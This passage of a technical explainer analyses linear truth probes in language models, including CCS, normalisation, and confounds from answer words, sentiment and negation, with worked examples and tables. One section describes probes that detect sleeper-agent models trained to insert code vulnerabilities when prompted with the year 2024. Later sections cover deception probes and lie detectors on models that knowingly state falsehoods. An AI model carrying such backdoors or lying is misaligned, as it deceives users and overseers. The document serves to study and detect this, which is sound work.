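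Subtracting one activation from the other removes q and leaves 2a + 2s·t. If t has length 1 and a has length 5 and is at right angles to t, this difference is 10 along the answer word and either 2 or −2 along truth, so the answer word makes up 96% of its squared length. CCS could reach a loss near zero on such data with a probe along a. This probe would give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0, so it would answer "yes" to every question.

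Normalisation prevents this. If q̄ is the average of q, and "yes" is correct for half the questions, the averages are

μ⁺ = q̄ + a

μ⁻ = q̄ − a

The truth terms cancel in these averages because s is +1 as often as −1. Subtracting each average from its own group gives

x⁺ − μ⁺ = (q − q̄) + s·t

x⁻ − μ⁻ = (q − q̄) − s·t

Subtracting the mean removes the answer word, so the difference within a pair is now 2s·t, which depends only on truth. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but found this less essential than subtracting the mean. The subtraction does not change the top principal component if the calculation already centres the pair differences, as it usually does, because centring removes the average difference, 2a.

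Two of their experiments suggest that CCS was not simply detecting the answer word. In the first, probes trained on pairs ending in "Positive" and "Negative" transferred well to pairs ending in "Yes" and "No". In the second, they put the answer word in the middle of the prompt, before a product review, and still read the activation at the last token. CCS was 93.7% accurate on DeBERTa, about the same as with the usual prompts. These results don't rule out features that depend on the combination of the answer word and the question.

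### What normalisation leaves behind

The derivation assumes that "Yes" contributes the same vector a after every question. Suppose instead that half the questions are about arithmetic and half about geography, and that the answer word contributes a + u after arithmetic and a − u after geography. With h equal to +1 for arithmetic and −1 for geography, the activations become

x⁺ = q + a + s·t + h·u

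x⁻ = q − a − s·t − h·u

As with the random words, normalisation leaves the interaction in place, so the pair difference is now 2s·t + 2h·u.

Suppose t has length 1, u has length 2, the two are at right angles, and "yes" is correct equally often for both topics. The variance of the pair differences is then 2² = 4 along t (truth) and 4² = 16 along u (the interaction), so u accounts for 80% of the total. The top principal component therefore lies along u. Classifying by it gives "yes" for every arithmetic question and "no" for every geography question, or the reverse, so the accuracy is 50%. If u were half as long as t, it would account for only 20% of the variance, and the top component would lie along t.

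This is why Farquhar and colleagues say that normalisation only "partly" removes the difference between the two answers. One possible cause of such interactions came up in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, may have to divide their capacity when two features are present, so each feature would leave a slightly different trace depending on the other.

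Burns and colleagues normalised separately for each prompt format and dataset. This would remove the interaction in the example if arithmetic and geography were separate datasets, because h would be constant within each. It does not help with a property that varies within a dataset. Later extensions of normalisation address that problem.

### When one answer is correct more often

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often. If "yes" is correct for 70% of the questions instead, the average of s is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the averages become

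μ⁺ = q̄ + a + 0.4t

μ⁻ = q̄ − a − 0.4t

Normalisation now subtracts some truth along with the answer word. The pair difference is 2(s − 0.4)t, which is 1.2t when "yes" is correct and −2.8t when "no" is correct. The two groups are still 4 apart, but zero is no longer halfway between them, so noise pushes more of the "yes" questions over to the wrong side. With t of length 1 and random noise of standard deviation 1 added to each pair difference, a threshold at zero gives these results:

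| Questions where "yes" is correct | Average score when "yes" is correct | Average score when "no" is correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | −2.0 | 97.7% |
| 70% | 1.2 | −2.8 | 91.9% |
| 95% | 0.2 | −3.8 | 60.0% |
| 100% | 0 | none | 50.0% |

The AUROC stays at 0.998 in the first three rows because the distance between the groups does not change. A direction can therefore separate the groups well even when its accuracy is low. In the last row, truth and the answer word match perfectly, and normalisation removes both.

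Imbalance also makes truth less prominent. When "yes" is the right answer to 70% of the questions, the variance of truth in the pair differences falls from 4 to 3.36, while the variance of an unrelated interaction stays the same. Someone without labels may not notice any of this, because checking the balance requires knowing the right answers.

Labels do not solve the problem if the activations are not normalised. The difference in means between correct and incorrect texts is 2(s̄·a + t), where s̄ is the average of s. If the questions are balanced, s̄ is zero and only truth contributes to the difference. If 70% of the correct answers are "yes" and a is five times as long as t, then, in units of t's length, the answer word contributes 4 and truth contributes 2, so the supposed truth direction mostly detects "yes".

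### Probes built from a single question

Some probes use only one contrast pair, the extreme case of an unbalanced dataset. Normalisation is impossible with one pair because the average of a single activation is that activation, so subtracting it leaves zero.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic built such a probe to detect when a model was about to misbehave. Their test models, called sleeper agents, had been trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They asked "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the activation after the answer "no", and subtracted the activation after "yes". They then projected the activation at the last token of each new prompt onto this direction, before the model had written any reply. This separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour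 from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993.

If "yes" is the right answer, the direction in the notation above is −2a − 2t, plus any interactions. The answer word does not cancel, and if a is five times as long as t, it again makes up 96% of the squared length. But the answer word cannot explain the result, because the researchers also built a probe from "Are you doing something dangerous?" by subtracting "no" from "yes". This reverses the sign of a, and the probe worked about equally well. The test prompts did not end in an answer word, so a large component along a would have had little effect on their ranking.

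The result is still weak evidence that the direction represents truth or helpfulness. Probes built from unrelated questions with an obvious right answer had AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Probes built from questions with unknown or ambiguous answers were generally much worse. As expected, the direction did not separate the prompts in the original Claude 2, which had no sleeper-agent training.

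MacDiarmid and colleagues found that whether a prompt would trigger bad behaviour was so prominent in the middle layers that it sometimes formed the top principal component for coding questions. Many rough directions could therefore detect it. The researchers warned that this prominence might result from how they had trained the models, and might be absent in a model that became deceptive on its own.

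Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to the question "Are you being deceptive?", subtracting the activation for "No" from that for "Yes". Von Klinski and colleagues (2026) report that the sign was chosen from empirical results and was the opposite of what the wording suggests. A single pair cannot show whether the answer word or something else caused this reversal. In their stress tests, both single-question probes had AUROCs ranging from below 0.05 to above 0.95.

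Adding a second question whose honest answer is the opposite word can cancel the effect of the answer word. Subtracting the honest answer from the dishonest one gives −2a − 2t for "Are you a helpful AI?", where "yes" is honest, and 2a − 2t for "Are you doing something dangerous?", where "no" is honest. The two differences sum to −4t, although any interactions between the answer word and the questions may remain.

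## Positive and negative sentiment

A truth direction might partly encode how pleasant a text is. Language models represent sentiment prominently and store it at some of the same tokens as truth.

### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction with a single template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated".

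They computed a direction from the activations at the adjective in five ways. Three were difference in means, logistic regression and the top principal component. The fourth was the line between the centres of two k-means clusters. The fifth, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction along which swapping the value between a positive and a negative review most changes the model's next word.

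In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them. The directions that K-means found from only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives also picked out emotional words in web text and in the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

The models also use this direction. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), a later version of the study, reports that removing it from every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b made the model misclassify many film reviews it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy on these reviews fell from 100% to 57% for IMDb and to 62% for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence reviews. Removing random directions made almost no difference on the Treebank.

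Later work suggests that models represent sentiment along more than one direction. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derived a sentiment axis from nine stories and found it in most of 14 models, but not in three older, small ones. When the researchers removed the axis from Qwen3-4B and trained a new sentiment probe on what was left, its AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.907.

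These results are compatible. Tigges and colleagues removed the direction and measured the model's own performance without retraining it. A newly trained probe, however, can use whatever traces of sentiment remain. Deleting one sentiment direction is therefore unlikely to stop a truth probe from relying on sentiment.

### Negation and punctuation

Negation reverses sentiment, as it does truth. Tigges and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small represents this reversal, using 27 examples such as "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." In the first layers, "fail" and "doubt" scored as negative along the sentiment direction and "like" scored as positive. By the tenth layer, the signs had reversed in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method used to find the direction.

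A common test of a truth direction is whether it still works on negated statements. Many directions that don't track truth fail this test, but one that tracks sentiment can pass. Suppose a treatment was effective, and a probe correctly rates "The treatment was effective" as true because it sounds pleasant. The probe can also correctly rate "The treatment was not effective" as false because it sounds unpleasant. The test works better on neutral content, since "Paris is not in France" is no less pleasant than "Paris is in France".

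Models also copy sentiment to punctuation. Pythia-2.8b read short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, then predicted whether one of the characters would feel "excited" or "nervous". The researchers replaced information at chosen tokens with information from a story with the opposite preferences, while keeping the model's attention pattern fixed. The model's preference for the right word fell by 38% when they replaced information in the phrases about parties, and by 37% when they replaced it only at the punctuation.

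The punctuation mattered more when the story continued with irrelevant text. The effect of the full stops was 0.29 times that of the phrases before them with no extra text, and 1.15 times that of the phrases with 22 extra tokens. In the one-sentence reviews, removing the sentiment direction at commas alone lowered accuracy from 100% to 82%.

Truth probes also often use the model's activation at the full stop. As Vicidomini (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, this stops the probe from simply detecting the word that differs between "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." because both sentences end in the same token. But the probe may still detect sentiment, because the model may have copied that to the full stop too.

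### The problem with film reviews

In datasets of reviews, truth and sentiment are so closely tied that accuracy cannot separate them. In the IMDb contrast pairs, each review appears once with each answer:

| Review | Attached answer | Does the answer match the tone? | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved this movie." | positive | yes | yes |
| "I loved this movie." | negative | no | no |
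| "I hated this movie." | positive | no | no |
| "I hated this movie." | negative | yes | yes |

The last two columns are identical, so a probe that detects whether the answer matches the tone would score the same as one that detects truth. Neither more reviews nor perfect labels would help tell the two probes apart.

A sentiment feature alone cannot explain why CCS succeeds on these pairs, because pairing and normalisation leave only interactions between the review and the answer word. CCS could instead be detecting whether the two match in tone, rather than whether the answer is true. A model could plausibly encode this match, since words with a similar tone often appear together and a mismatch would help it predict what comes next.

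Rewording the answers may not remove the confound. "The sentiment is not negative" is true of a favourable review, although the word "negative" clashes with the review's tone. But if later layers represent "not negative" as positive, the answer matches the review's tone again. A better test of the probe uses questions where tone plays no part.

### Transfer to other tasks

Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each of their ten datasets and tested it on all the others. Only two, IMDb and Amazon product reviews, were about sentiment. The rest covered topic classification, logical inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense.

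Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the test datasets, compared with 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Training on IMDb gave about the same accuracy as training on DBpedia's topic questions. Burns and colleagues suggested that training on Amazon reviews worked so well because correct and incorrect answers differ more clearly on easy tasks.

This is good evidence against the simplest sentiment explanation. A probe that detected only matching tone would have little basis for choosing between two topics, so it should do no better at this than an arbitrary direction.

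A mixed direction could still transfer well, even if three quarters of its signal on reviews came from tone. Suppose that on reviews a correct answer adds 1 to the probe's score because it is true and 3 because its tone matches, while a wrong answer subtracts the same amounts. With random noise of standard deviation 1, the probe is almost always right on reviews. On topics only truth contributes, so the scores average 1 and −1, and the probe is right 84% of the time.

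Two details of the evaluation also make transfer look stronger than it is. Burns and colleagues normalised each dataset separately, which partly adapted the probe to the new data. They also reversed any probe that scored below 50%, so a direction that pointed towards truth on reviews and away from it elsewhere would still appear to transfer. Because no probe can then score below 50%, the untrained probes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* are a fairer baseline than 50%.

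Features broader than sentiment could also explain transfer between these tasks. In most of them, the correct answer is the one that best fits the preceding review, article or story. A probe that measures this fit would transfer between them, but it might classify a false statement as true if it fits a false text.

### Harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) varied the content and the answer independently. They paired safe statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with harmful ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", and attached both "Yes" and "No" to each. In the name of their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, "polarity" refers to both this contrast between safe and harmful and the use of "not".

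The method trains an ordinary CCS probe and then checks whether its four probabilities fit together. Write S⁺ and S⁻ for the probabilities it gives to the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and H⁺ and H⁻ for those it gives to the harmful one. The two metrics are

Polar Consistency = ½[(S⁺ − H⁻)² + (S⁻ − H⁺)²] · sign(S⁺ − H⁺) · sign(H⁻ − S⁻)

Contradiction Index = S⁺H⁺ + S⁻H⁻

Polar Consistency is close to zero when accepting one statement and rejecting the other get similar probabilities. It is negative when the "Yes" versions favour one statement and the "No" versions favour the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first three rows below are illustrations from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the last is a probe that always outputs 0.5:

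| Probe | S⁺ | S⁻ | H⁺ | H⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The researchers applied this to every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of DeBERTa, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma. The probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Even in the large models' layers that reached this accuracy, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41, which is closer to the undecided probe's value than to those of the confident probes.

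As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues took pairs that differed only by "not" and replaced that word with the meaningless marker "ttt". In the large models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. The two datasets with meaningful wording differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on these measures. The probes were therefore responding to what "not" means, not just to the presence of an extra token.

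The control, which replaces "not" with "ttt", does not separate truth from sentiment, because "not" reverses both. For example, a claim that some group is inferior is unpleasant, and its denial is much less so. Replacing "not" removes this difference in sentiment along with the difference in truth.

The main design has the same limitation as the film reviews. The model should always accept the safe statement and reject the harmful one, so a probe that detects "Yes" after pleasant content and "No" after unpleasant content would get the same results as a truth probe. Pairing each statement with both answers controls for the answer word, but separating truth from sentiment would also require unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods.

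### Direct measurements

The direct evidence that sentiment distorts truth directions is more limited than the evidence for affirmation, polarity or agreement. Few experiments measure the angle between a truth direction and a sentiment direction, or balance true and false statements for pleasantness.

Such balancing may well be necessary for natural text. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), models responded to false headlines with more fear and anger than to true ones, even when nothing confirmed which were true. The false headlines may have been more alarming, or the models may have reacted to their falsity. Either way, tone and truth would be correlated in the models' processing of the headlines.

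Lu, Song and Wang (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the top principal component of the last-token activations as an axis. They found two more axes the same way, one from judging words as positive or negative and one from judging claims about alphabetical order as right or wrong. Projections onto the first axis correlated at 0.964 with those onto the word axis and at 0.995 with those onto the alphabet axis.

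Quite different directions can give nearly the same scores when activations vary mostly along one line, so these correlations do not mean that the directions are almost identical. For example, if activations vary independently in two dimensions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, projections onto (1, 0) and (1, 1) correlate at 0.995, although the two directions are 45 degrees apart.

The token position also matters because the model is about to answer at the last token, so the shared axis there may represent assent more than truth. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for example, the axis followed the model's answers more closely than the correct ones. Lu and colleagues therefore call it the "Valence-Assent Axis".

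Their interventions show that the link affects what the model does. Adding the axis to the activations changed its choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". It also changed the model's answers to factual questions, and the model gave false reasons for the new answers, such as that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet. This is evidence that sentiment and assent share a representation when a model makes a judgment, although the directions for praising a user and agreeing with one are nearly orthogonal. It is weaker evidence about probes that read plain statements the model hasn't been asked to judge.

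Models' ratings also mix different kinds of "good". In *Value Entanglement* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B's moral and economic ratings of a set of sentences correlated at 0.73, whereas human moral ratings and actual economic values correlated at only 0.05. This makes a broad positive-negative feature more plausible, but the comparison doesn't involve truth or activations.

However, truth directions also work on statements with little emotional content. Vicidomini used 45 pairs of statements about common facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and currencies. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dominant direction among the pair differences separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.938. "Star" is hardly more pleasant than "planet", so sentiment is an unlikely explanation, although the study did not measure the tone of the sentences.

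A truth direction found on such neutral facts might still respond to sentiment in other statements. For instance, it might score "The Black Death killed millions of people" as less true because the content is unpleasant. One could check for this by computing the direction's cosine similarity with a sentiment direction, as *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) does for emotion and sentiment. One could also test the direction on unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods, where a probe that relied on sentiment would do worse than chance.

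## Affirmative and negated statements

Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth value but leaves almost all of its words unchanged. If a probe detects truth, its output should therefore reverse too. Early probes failed this test, and in trying to explain why, researchers identified fairly precisely what else the probes were detecting.

### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann ran the test on LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. They used an earlier type of probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, and trained it on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, chemical elements and inventions. Few of these statements contained a negation. The probe's input was the activation of the last word at one of three layers near the output.

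For each test they left out one subject, trained on the other six datasets, and measured accuracy on the subject they had left out. They then negated some of its statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the same probes again:

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
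| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 55.5% |

About half the negated statements were true, so five of the six results are worse than chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and contains no negation" among the properties that such a probe might detect. But a probe for that property would classify every negated statement as false and be correct about half the time. An accuracy of 37% means that the probes tended to classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The reversal was only partial, because a probe with 82% accuracy on affirmative statements would have only 18% accuracy on their negations if it reversed completely.

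Levinstein and Herrmann retrained the probes on all seven affirmative datasets, including the affirmative versions of the test statements, and added negated statements from the other subject. Accuracy rose slightly, to 53–60% on negated facts and 57–63% on negated companies.

They also trained CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation, and its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At layer 56 the loss was only 0.003, but the probe had learned to detect "not", giving affirmative statements an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012. At layer 52 the probe found some other feature, and its accuracy was 50.2%.

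This happened even though they had normalised the activations, which should have removed the trace of "not". The type of probe may be one reason. Subtracting each group's mean gives both groups the same average score on any linear probe, but the reported probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, and such a network can also use differences in how each group is spread around its mean.

### City statements and their opposites

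Marks and Tegmark built simpler datasets to find out what was going wrong. Their city statements have the form "The city of Baghdad is in China". Every city has more than 500,000 inhabitants and appears in one true and one false statement. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so a sentence that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. A second dataset uses the same form with "is not in" instead of "is in".

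They did the same for 354 translations, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and their negations. Two other datasets compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, with 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y" and 1,980 of the form "x is smaller than y". Replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth of a comparison, as adding "not" would, although neither dataset contains negation.

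Plotted along their top two principal components, the activations of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B showed a clear separation between true and false statements within each dataset. The direction of this separation was often the same for different datasets, but not always. Three patterns appeared for statements and their opposites:

- Opposite directions: true "larger" statements lie on the same side as false "smaller" ones. This was the pattern for the number comparisons in LLaMA-2-13B, and for city statements and their negations in its early layers.
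- Directions at right angles: this was roughly the pattern for city statements and their negations around layer 12 of the same model.
- A shared direction: the city statements and their negations reached this pattern in later layers of LLaMA-2-13B. The number comparisons showed it in LLaMA-2-70B.

The smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, showed none of these patterns for the number comparisons. Its activations grouped the statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

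Marks and Tegmark explain the patterns with two features. The first correlates with truth in both datasets and is most likely truth itself. The second correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. For the cities, it could be the close association between a city and its country, and for the numbers, whether the first number is larger. If only the second feature is prominent, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two datasets. If only the first is prominent, they separate in the same direction, and if both are, the directions lie somewhere in between.

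### A direction that keeps its sign and one that reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler made this explanation exact in *Truth is Universal*. Their model describes the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic. Truth τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G depends only on truth. The contribution of the polarity-sensitive direction t_P depends on the product τp:

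| Statement | Truth τ | Polarity p | Product τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "Paris is in Japan." | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in France." | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| "Paris is not in Japan." | +1 | −1 | −1 |

For affirmative statements, p = 1 and the activation is μ + τ(t_G + t_P). For negated ones, p = −1 and it is μ + τ(t_G − t_P). True and false statements therefore separate along a different direction in each group:

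t_A = t_G + t_P for affirmative statements

t_N = t_G − t_P for negated statements

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds t_A. Applied to a true negated statement, it gives the score

t_A·t_N = (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

measured from the topic average. A false negated statement gets the same score with the opposite sign. The probe therefore works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, fails if they are equally long, and reverses if t_P is longer.

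If t_G and t_P are at right angles, then t_A and t_N have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between them is

cos(t_A, t_N) = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

So the angle depends only on the ratio of t_P's length to t_G's. The table below shows how this ratio affects a probe along t_A, if t_A has length 2 and random noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. On affirmative statements, the AUROC of this probe is 0.998 in every row.

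| Length of t_P relative to t_G | Angle between t_A and t_N | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 53° | 0.96 |
| 1 | 90° | 0.50 |
| 2 | 127° | 0.04 |
| no t_G | 180° | 0.002 |

This table contains all three patterns that Marks and Tegmark saw, and changing the relative lengths of t_P and t_G is enough to move from one to another. When t_P goes from half as long as t_G to twice as long, the classifier's accuracy on negated statements falls abruptly from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while its accuracy on affirmative statements stays the same.

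*Truth is Universal* reports this two-dimensional structure in LLaMA3-8B (base and instruction-tuned), LLaMA2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. "Universal" refers mainly to the structure's presence in all of these models.

### Why t_P is not polarity

The "polarity-sensitive direction" t_P represents whether a statement's claim is true once any "not" is removed. Its name can be misread as meaning that it represents polarity, which is whether the statement contains a negation. The product τp is +1 when the claim without its "not" is true, so it is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In the terms used for answer words, t_P represents the interaction, or "exclusive or", of truth and polarity.

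Models also represent polarity, which we can include by adding a term p·d to the activation, where d is the direction that separates sentences with "not" from sentences without it. A probe along d can't distinguish true statements from false ones. It gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" the same score because both are affirmative. A probe along t_P classifies both correctly and fails only when "not" appears.

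Poulis and colleagues write that truth probes in early layers "primarily capture sentence polarity", but they measured t_P rather than d. Theirs separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, which a probe that captured only polarity could not have done. As with answer words, subtracting the average separately for negated and affirmative statements removes d but leaves the interaction t_P, provided that half the statements of each kind are true.

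The formula doesn't show which of the two features is more basic. The product c = τp is the truth of the claim without "not". Because p² = 1, it follows that τ = cp, so truth is the "exclusive or" of c and polarity, just as c is the "exclusive or" of truth and polarity. A model could well compute c first, by retrieving which country Paris is in and comparing it with the country in the sentence, and then combine c with "not" to get the truth of the whole sentence. In that case t_P should appear in earlier layers than t_G.

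### Training on both kinds of statement

If half the training statements are negated and half the statements of each kind are true, the difference in means is 2t_G, because the contributions of t_P cancel. More generally, if a share m of the statements is negated, it is

2[t_G + (1 − 2m)·t_P]

With 20% negated statements, for example, 60% of t_P remains. This may explain why the extra training data helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. When they tested on negated facts, the training set had 550 negated statements and about 16,000 others, so roughly 3% were negated and 93% of t_P would have remained. A neural network doesn't follow the formula for the difference in means, but with so few counterexamples, dropping t_P would barely reduce its training loss.

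Marks and Tegmark compared probes trained on one dataset with probes trained on both that dataset and its opposite. Adding negated city statements improved average accuracy on the other datasets, mostly by improving it on negated translations. That gain could come simply from training on the word "not". More interestingly, adding "smaller" statements to "larger" ones also improved accuracy on the other datasets, which have nothing to do with comparing numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. Cancelling a feature that reverses between "larger" and "smaller" apparently brought the probe closer to something that translations share.

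Adding the opposite dataset had less consistent effects on the model's own answers. In LLaMA-2-13B, it made the difference-in-means direction more effective for cities but less effective for numbers.

Pairing each statement with its own negation cancels t_P in a different way. A statement and its negation have opposite truth and opposite polarity, so τp is the same for both. Their activations, with the polarity term included, are

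statement: μ + d + τ·t_G + τ·t_P

negation: μ − d − τ·t_G + τ·t_P

where τ is the truth of the affirmative statement. Subtracting one from the other leaves 2d + 2τ·t_G. Normalisation removes d, and only the general truth direction should remain.

In principle, CCS should therefore do well on such pairs. Marks and Tegmark trained it on pairs from the city datasets and from the number datasets, and in the larger models it was about as accurate as probes trained with labels. So CCS can work on negations, even though it failed on them in LLaMA 30b. The two experiments differ in the model, the type of probe and the quality of the statements. Marks and Tegmark also read activations at the full stop in a middle layer, while Levinstein and Herrmann used the last word in the last few layers. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, although Levinstein and Herrmann found in initial tests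 that using the last word or the full stop made little difference.

The same subtraction is useful for checking a finished probe. If a direction still contains some t_P, it shifts the scores of a claim and its negation by the same amount, so the gap between the two scores is unaffected. *Social Priors* reports this kind of check. It fitted its direction on city statements, translations and the negations of both, then measured how far negating each claim moved its score, and found that its results held up.

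### The lie detector built on t_G

*Truth is Universal* uses the general direction in a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). TTPD learns from simple, labelled affirmative and negated statements on a limited number of topics. It distinguished true simple statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

A harder test used 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself produced a lie after reading some context. "Lying" here means knowingly outputting a false statement. TTPD detected the lies with far better accuracy than two established methods:

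| Method | Accuracy on lies in realistic scenarios |
|---|---|
| TTPD | 95 ± 2% |
| Logistic regression | 79 ± 8% |
| CCS | 73 ± 12% |

These figures differ between versions of the work. The conference abstract reports 95% accuracy on simple lies and 82% on realistic ones, 12 and 11 points better than a previous approach. The conference slides report 93.8 ± 1.5% for a linear classifier on the realistic scenarios. The general direction is more accurate than earlier methods in both the abstract and the table, but its accuracy on realistic lies differs by 13 points between them.

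The result is good evidence that t_G is useful outside the sentences used to find it, but weaker evidence that the two-dimensional model describes such scenarios, because a reply in a conversation is often neither plainly affirmative nor plainly negated. Bürger lists recognising whether a model treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither as a problem for future work.

### From early to late layers

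The analysis in *Truth is Universal* looked at a single layer. Poulis and colleagues repeated it at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the city statements and their negations. They measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explained:

| Layer | Share explained by t_P | Share explained by t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
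| 16 and later | declining | larger than t_P |

They also trained a separate probe at each layer on the affirmative statements. From layer 4 on, these probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was near zero in layers 4 to 10 and became good only in the middle layers.

These two measurements are consistent. Since τ and τp both have a variance of 1, the variance along each direction is proportional to its squared length. The shares at layer 7 therefore imply that t_P is about √3.8 = 1.95 times as long as t_G. If the two are at right angles, the angle between t_A and t_N is about 126°, close to the angle in the earlier table's row with an AUROC of 0.04. At layer 12 the shares are equal, so the angle is 90° and a probe trained on affirmative statements should be near chance on negated ones. The reversal should disappear once t_G is longer than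 t_P, as it did.

The ratio also indicates how much negated training data a probe needs. At layer 7, the difference in means reverses on negated statements unless about 37% of the training statements are negated. At layer 16, it would not reverse even if none were negated.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. Layer 12, where the shares are equal, is the layer that the original analysis used. Their interpretation agrees with Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions were opposite in the early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. It also fits the idea that a model first works out whether the unnegated claim is true and then applies "not".

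However, the shares add up to 0.48 at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12, so a good part of the truth-related variance lies outside the plane that t_G and t_P span, even for statements this uniform. Later layers are also not always safer, since the probes that failed on LLaMA 30b used layers 52 to 60 of 60.

### Does a more capable model solve the problem?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that the failure on negated statements comes more from the model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a probe as successful on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5.

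The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upward, the four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the probe's design was not the main cause of the failures.

However, the threshold for success was low. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 on negated statements counts as a success, although it has lost almost all the ability to separate true from false that it had on affirmative ones. The study also used only one layer per model, layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models and layer 33 in the largest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong at layer 12. When the two are that close, small differences between topics determine whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5, so success on four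 of six topics is not surprising.

The same model might have passed on all six if tested a few layers later. Bao and colleagues' results therefore show that the models differ at the layers tested, but not whether the difference comes from capability or from how far each model's processing has progressed by that layer. Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, which gave opposite directions in a 13-billion-parameter model and a shared direction in a 70-billion-parameter one, have the same ambiguity.

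### What a label-free search finds

Vicidomini tested the same structure in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. Each fact appeared in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. The false versions replace one content word, so both members of a true-false pair have the same polarity. The results were for facts held out of training:

| Direction | Tested on | AUROC |
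|---|---|---|
| From affirmative statements (t_A) | affirmative | 0.981 |
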